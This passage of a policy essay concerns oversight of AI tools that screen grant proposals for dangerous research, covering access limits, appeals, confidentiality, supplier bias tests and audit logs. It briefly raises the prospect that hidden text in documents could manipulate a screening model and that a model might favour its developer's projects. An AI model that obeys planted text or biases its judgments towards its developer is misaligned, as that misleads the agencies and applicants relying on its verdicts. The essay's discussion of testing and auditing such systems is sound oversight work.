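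The courts have mostly ruled against these cancellations, but the litigation continues. In June 2025 a judge called the NIH's directives "arbitrary and capricious" and ordered it to restore some grants (Waldman, 2025, *Federal Judge Deems Trump Administration’s Termination of NIH Grants Illegal*). That August the Supreme Court temporarily let the NIH withhold the money, because a narrow majority thought claims for it probably belonged in another court. In the California case, an appeals court upheld an order restoring grants, and the government has asked the Supreme Court to overturn it, according to *Trump and Pete Hegseth Dealt Supreme Court Blow* (RadarOnline, 2026), a tabloid report based on the court papers. A Massachusetts judge has separately ruled that the government can't end existing grants solely because of the president's current priorities. On 3 November she refused to suspend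 that ruling during the government's appeal (Manganis, 2026, *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling*).

Meanwhile the screening became more systematic. NIH staff guidance (2025) requires the agency's institutes to run ongoing projects and applications due for funding through a text-analysis tool that looks for terms suggesting "misalignment" with agency priorities. The institutes must resolve any problems before issuing an award. When NOTUS's *NIH Pauses New Funding for Grants That Include ‘Health Equity,’ ‘Structural Racism’* reported on the guidance, it was unclear which terms the tool would flag or who had developed it. An NIH spokesperson told Government Executive (2026) that funding decisions depend on scientific merit, public health priorities, available money and federal requirements.

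The White House budget office is also exploring AI that would flag grants out of line with the president's agenda. Its director, Russell Vought, told Congress that agency officials would still make the decisions, according to FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants*. He added, correctly, that every administration aligns spending with its own objectives. Elected governments are entitled to set research priorities, but a hazard forecaster is more open to abuse than a tool like this because its flags look like technical findings. A judge would find it much harder to tell whether a 2% risk estimate for a vaccine study was honest than to see that "structural racism" is a political search term.

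McMahon could establish what DOGE had done because the lawsuit forced the government to hand over its records and made the two employees testify, a process that took about a year. An operator of a hazard forecaster should therefore be required to keep every instruction, model version and score from the start, and to settle its definition of danger in writing before it screens anything.

### What each party would receive

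In NIH peer review, the investigator, her institution, the agency's programme staff and its advisory council can see the reviewers' critiques and scores, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). Hazard forecasts would need tighter limits on access, because a list of dangerous projects, which might include the university team's plan to alter a farm-animal virus, could help attackers.

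1. The applicant learns that her plan needs closer review, which outcome in the policy it might produce, which passages in her own proposal raised the concern, and how to respond. She doesn't see the forecast probability or what the system inferred from other people's work.
2. The university's review committee receives the same notice, plus any precautions it must enforce. It learns nothing about proposals from other universities.
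3. A few named officials at the funding agency see the probability of a dangerous result with and without the grant, and the evidence for each. The system records every time someone opens the file.
4. Outside auditors can inspect everything, including the instructions, the model version and a random sample of unflagged proposals. They work on secure premises and can run the forecaster again to see whether it gives the same answer.
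5. The public sees the rules, the operator's name, the results of tests on planted cases, and yearly totals of flags, refusals and successful appeals.

The number of people with access matters as well as their roles. If each person had a 1% chance of leaking the file in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be about 10% with ten people and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented and the calculation assumes that people act independently, but it shows why most of those involved should see only the part they need.

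In August 2026 the NIH proposed giving applicants less detail in ordinary review too, by replacing final scores with "most competitive", "competitive" and "not discussed". Mondaq's *End Of The Score?* warns that this could reduce transparency and make decisions look more political. The proposal would also withhold the scores from staff and advisory councils. For hazard forecasts, a broad category would be enough for most applicants, but the agency and the auditors need the actual probabilities to check the forecaster's calibration.

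### Reasons and appeals

An applicant has a strong claim to an explanation of the forecast. She knows her project better than the forecaster does and may be able to correct a misreading in one sentence. Without an explanation, she also can't tell whether a finding is based on the project's hazards or on politics.

Explaining why the forecaster flagged a plan may teach someone how to do harm. If it flagged a researcher's plan because the plan would complete a dangerous method when combined with two published papers, naming the papers would give the researcher the method. An attacker could also submit proposals just to collect the explanations.

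Most explanations needn't go that far, because telling the applicant which part of her own plan worries the reviewers reveals little she doesn't already know. Explanation is harder when the hazard comes from combining her project with other work. In those cases, an independent expert could argue on her behalf. British courts do something similar in some national-security cases, where a special advocate sees the secret evidence and argues for the person concerned, but generally can't discuss the case with that person afterwards. Critics object that this prevents the advocate from asking the client for an innocent explanation. In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that people under terrorism control orders must be told enough about the allegations to answer them. Hazard review could adopt the same minimum, and if the agency couldn't meet it safely, it could offer to fund a different project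 by the applicant.

Appeals can also release dangerous work. In the earlier example, an agency flagged about 500 proposals, of which four or five were dangerous. Suppose it held all of them, and an appeal panel cleared 90% of the harmless ones and 10% of the dangerous ones. About 450 harmless projects would go ahead, along with an average of 0.45 dangerous ones, or roughly one dangerous project for every thousand harmless ones. That rate may be acceptable for ordinary pathogen research, but probably not for proposals where someone can describe a route to a pandemic. The panel should require stronger evidence before clearing those few proposals.

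### Confidential proposals and commercial models

Unpublished proposals contain ideas that competitors could copy. In June 2023, NIH's *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Technologies is Prohibited* barred its scientific peer reviewers from using language models and other generative AI in their reviews. According to Mondaq's *ORI's Guidance On AI Misconduct*, the ban was still in force in August 2026, when new federal guidance on research misconduct appeared. NSF's *Notice to Research Community* sets a narrower rule. It forbids reviewers to upload proposals to AI tools that the agency hasn't approved, because NSF can't stop outside companies from recording and sharing the contents.

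The NIH rule applies to peer reviewers and doesn't stop the agency from analysing applications itself. NIH software has sorted funded projects into spending categories since 2009. HHS's *HIV-related grant classifier tool* describes another system, which NIH staff developed in-house to categorise grant text. NIH could run a hazard forecaster in the same way, but a university committee or outside panel would need its own rules before using one.

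The contract determines what a company could learn from a proposal. A public chatbot may store the text or use it for training. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors at the JCI* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) explains why their medical journals still forbid reviewers to use AI, and mentions two recent disputes. A biologist who had used Claude for years questioned the basis of Anthropic's discovery of a group of enzymes. A mathematician alleged that OpenAI may have exploited his group's work in its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Both companies deny drawing on the researchers' work, and neither dispute shows that they did. But a researcher who suspects a company of using her ideas has no easy way to find out whether it did.

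A contract can forbid training on the data or storing it, or the agency can rent computing power that only it can use. *GrantCheck*, the university tool that rewords politically sensitive terms, runs commercial and downloadable models inside a private cloud and deletes uploaded files after a day. Such systems still need testing, and GrantCheck's developers had not yet had outsiders test its security or checked whether text hidden in a document could manipulate it.

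Hazard screening makes a theft from the AI company's servers more harmful, because they could hold both the research proposals and the verdicts on them. A thief would then have the plans and know which ones were judged dangerous. The agency can avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own computers, but that model may be less capable.

### When the company has its own research

An agency that wants the strongest model has only a few suppliers. Those companies now also carry out scientific research, and some of their work on AI could count as dangerous. A company might therefore supply the system used to assess its own projects or a competitor's. It could benefit from delaying the competitor, and the model could be biased towards its developer even if the company didn't intend it.

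The agency can test for this by submitting the same proposal under different names. If the model referred 5% of proposals carrying its developer's name and 10% of those carrying a competitor's, about 435 of each would give a good chance of detecting the difference. The test would not detect a model that treats its developer's usual methods as safer, so the developer's own proposals should go to a different supplier's model and to human experts.

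Depending on a supplier causes problems even when the supplier is honest. The supplier can change or withdraw a model, which would make the agency's past tests much less useful. Suppliers also train public models to refuse detailed questions about dangerous biology, so the agency might need a special version that only the supplier can provide. The agency could protect itself by keeping a second system ready and owning the test cases, so it can evaluate a replacement quickly.

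### Rival states

A government has reason to doubt a rival's hazard warnings. If the United States flagged a line of Chinese virology as dangerous, Chinese officials might suspect an attempt to hold back their science, and if it didn't flag similar work of its own, they might also suspect an American weapons programme. The Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, so promises alone won't remove these suspicions.

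States can also use false information about research against their rivals. According to the journalist David Wise, the FBI used a double agent during the Cold War to give the Soviet Union misleading documents about American nerve-agent research, hoping to make Soviet scientists waste their effort. A government could do the same by leaking false hazard flags, and a rival that followed them might discover something dangerous by accident.

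Rival governments could cooperate without trusting each other's systems. Each could run its own forecaster on the same published papers, and they could then compare only the broad categories both had flagged. A warning that two rivals reached separately would be hard to dismiss as a trick by either. The method leaves out secret research, and the comparison reveals what each side has noticed. It therefore suits dangers, such as mirror bacteria, that threaten everyone and that scientists already discuss openly.

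### How much to publish

The main argument for openness is that outsiders can find mistakes. People who knew the humanities projects could see at once that some of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. Researchers can plan safer studies if they know the rules, and critics can improve a forecaster only if they can examine its methods. Publicity also makes abuse riskier, because an official who marks a disfavoured subject as dangerous knows that opponents will read the record. *Characterizing Coerced Word Removal from NIH Grants in Fiscal Year 2026*, a study by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, found relatively little transparency about how NIH staff make researchers remove words from grants.

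One reason to keep the forecasts secret is that attackers could use a list of dangerous projects. Another is that applicants who knew exactly what triggered a flag could reword their proposals to avoid it, as GrantCheck already helps them do for 238 politically sensitive terms. When more than 99% of flags are false, publishing them would also expose most of the scientists on the list to suspicion, and perhaps threats, for harmless work. Reviewers might then lower their risk estimates to avoid ruining a colleague's career, which would make the forecasts less accurate.

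The arguments for publication and for secrecy mostly apply to different documents. The operator should publish the rules, tests and totals, because they are the most useful for detecting abuse and the least useful to attackers. It should keep individual flags private, at least until the danger has passed. The exact wording of the instructions is a harder case, because publishing it would help both critics and people trying to evade the screen. Auditors could see the wording immediately, and the public could see it once the operator has replaced it.

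The operator can also prove later that it hasn't rewritten its private forecasts if it publishes a cryptographic hash each day. The hash is a short code computed from that day's complete log, and changing even one character of the log would produce a different hash. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the log, but outsiders could test guesses about the contents, so the operator should add random characters to the log before computing the hash. When auditors open the log years later, they can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. They would still need to make unannounced checks while the system is running, because a matching hash wouldn't prove that the original forecasts were honest or that the operator logged every one.
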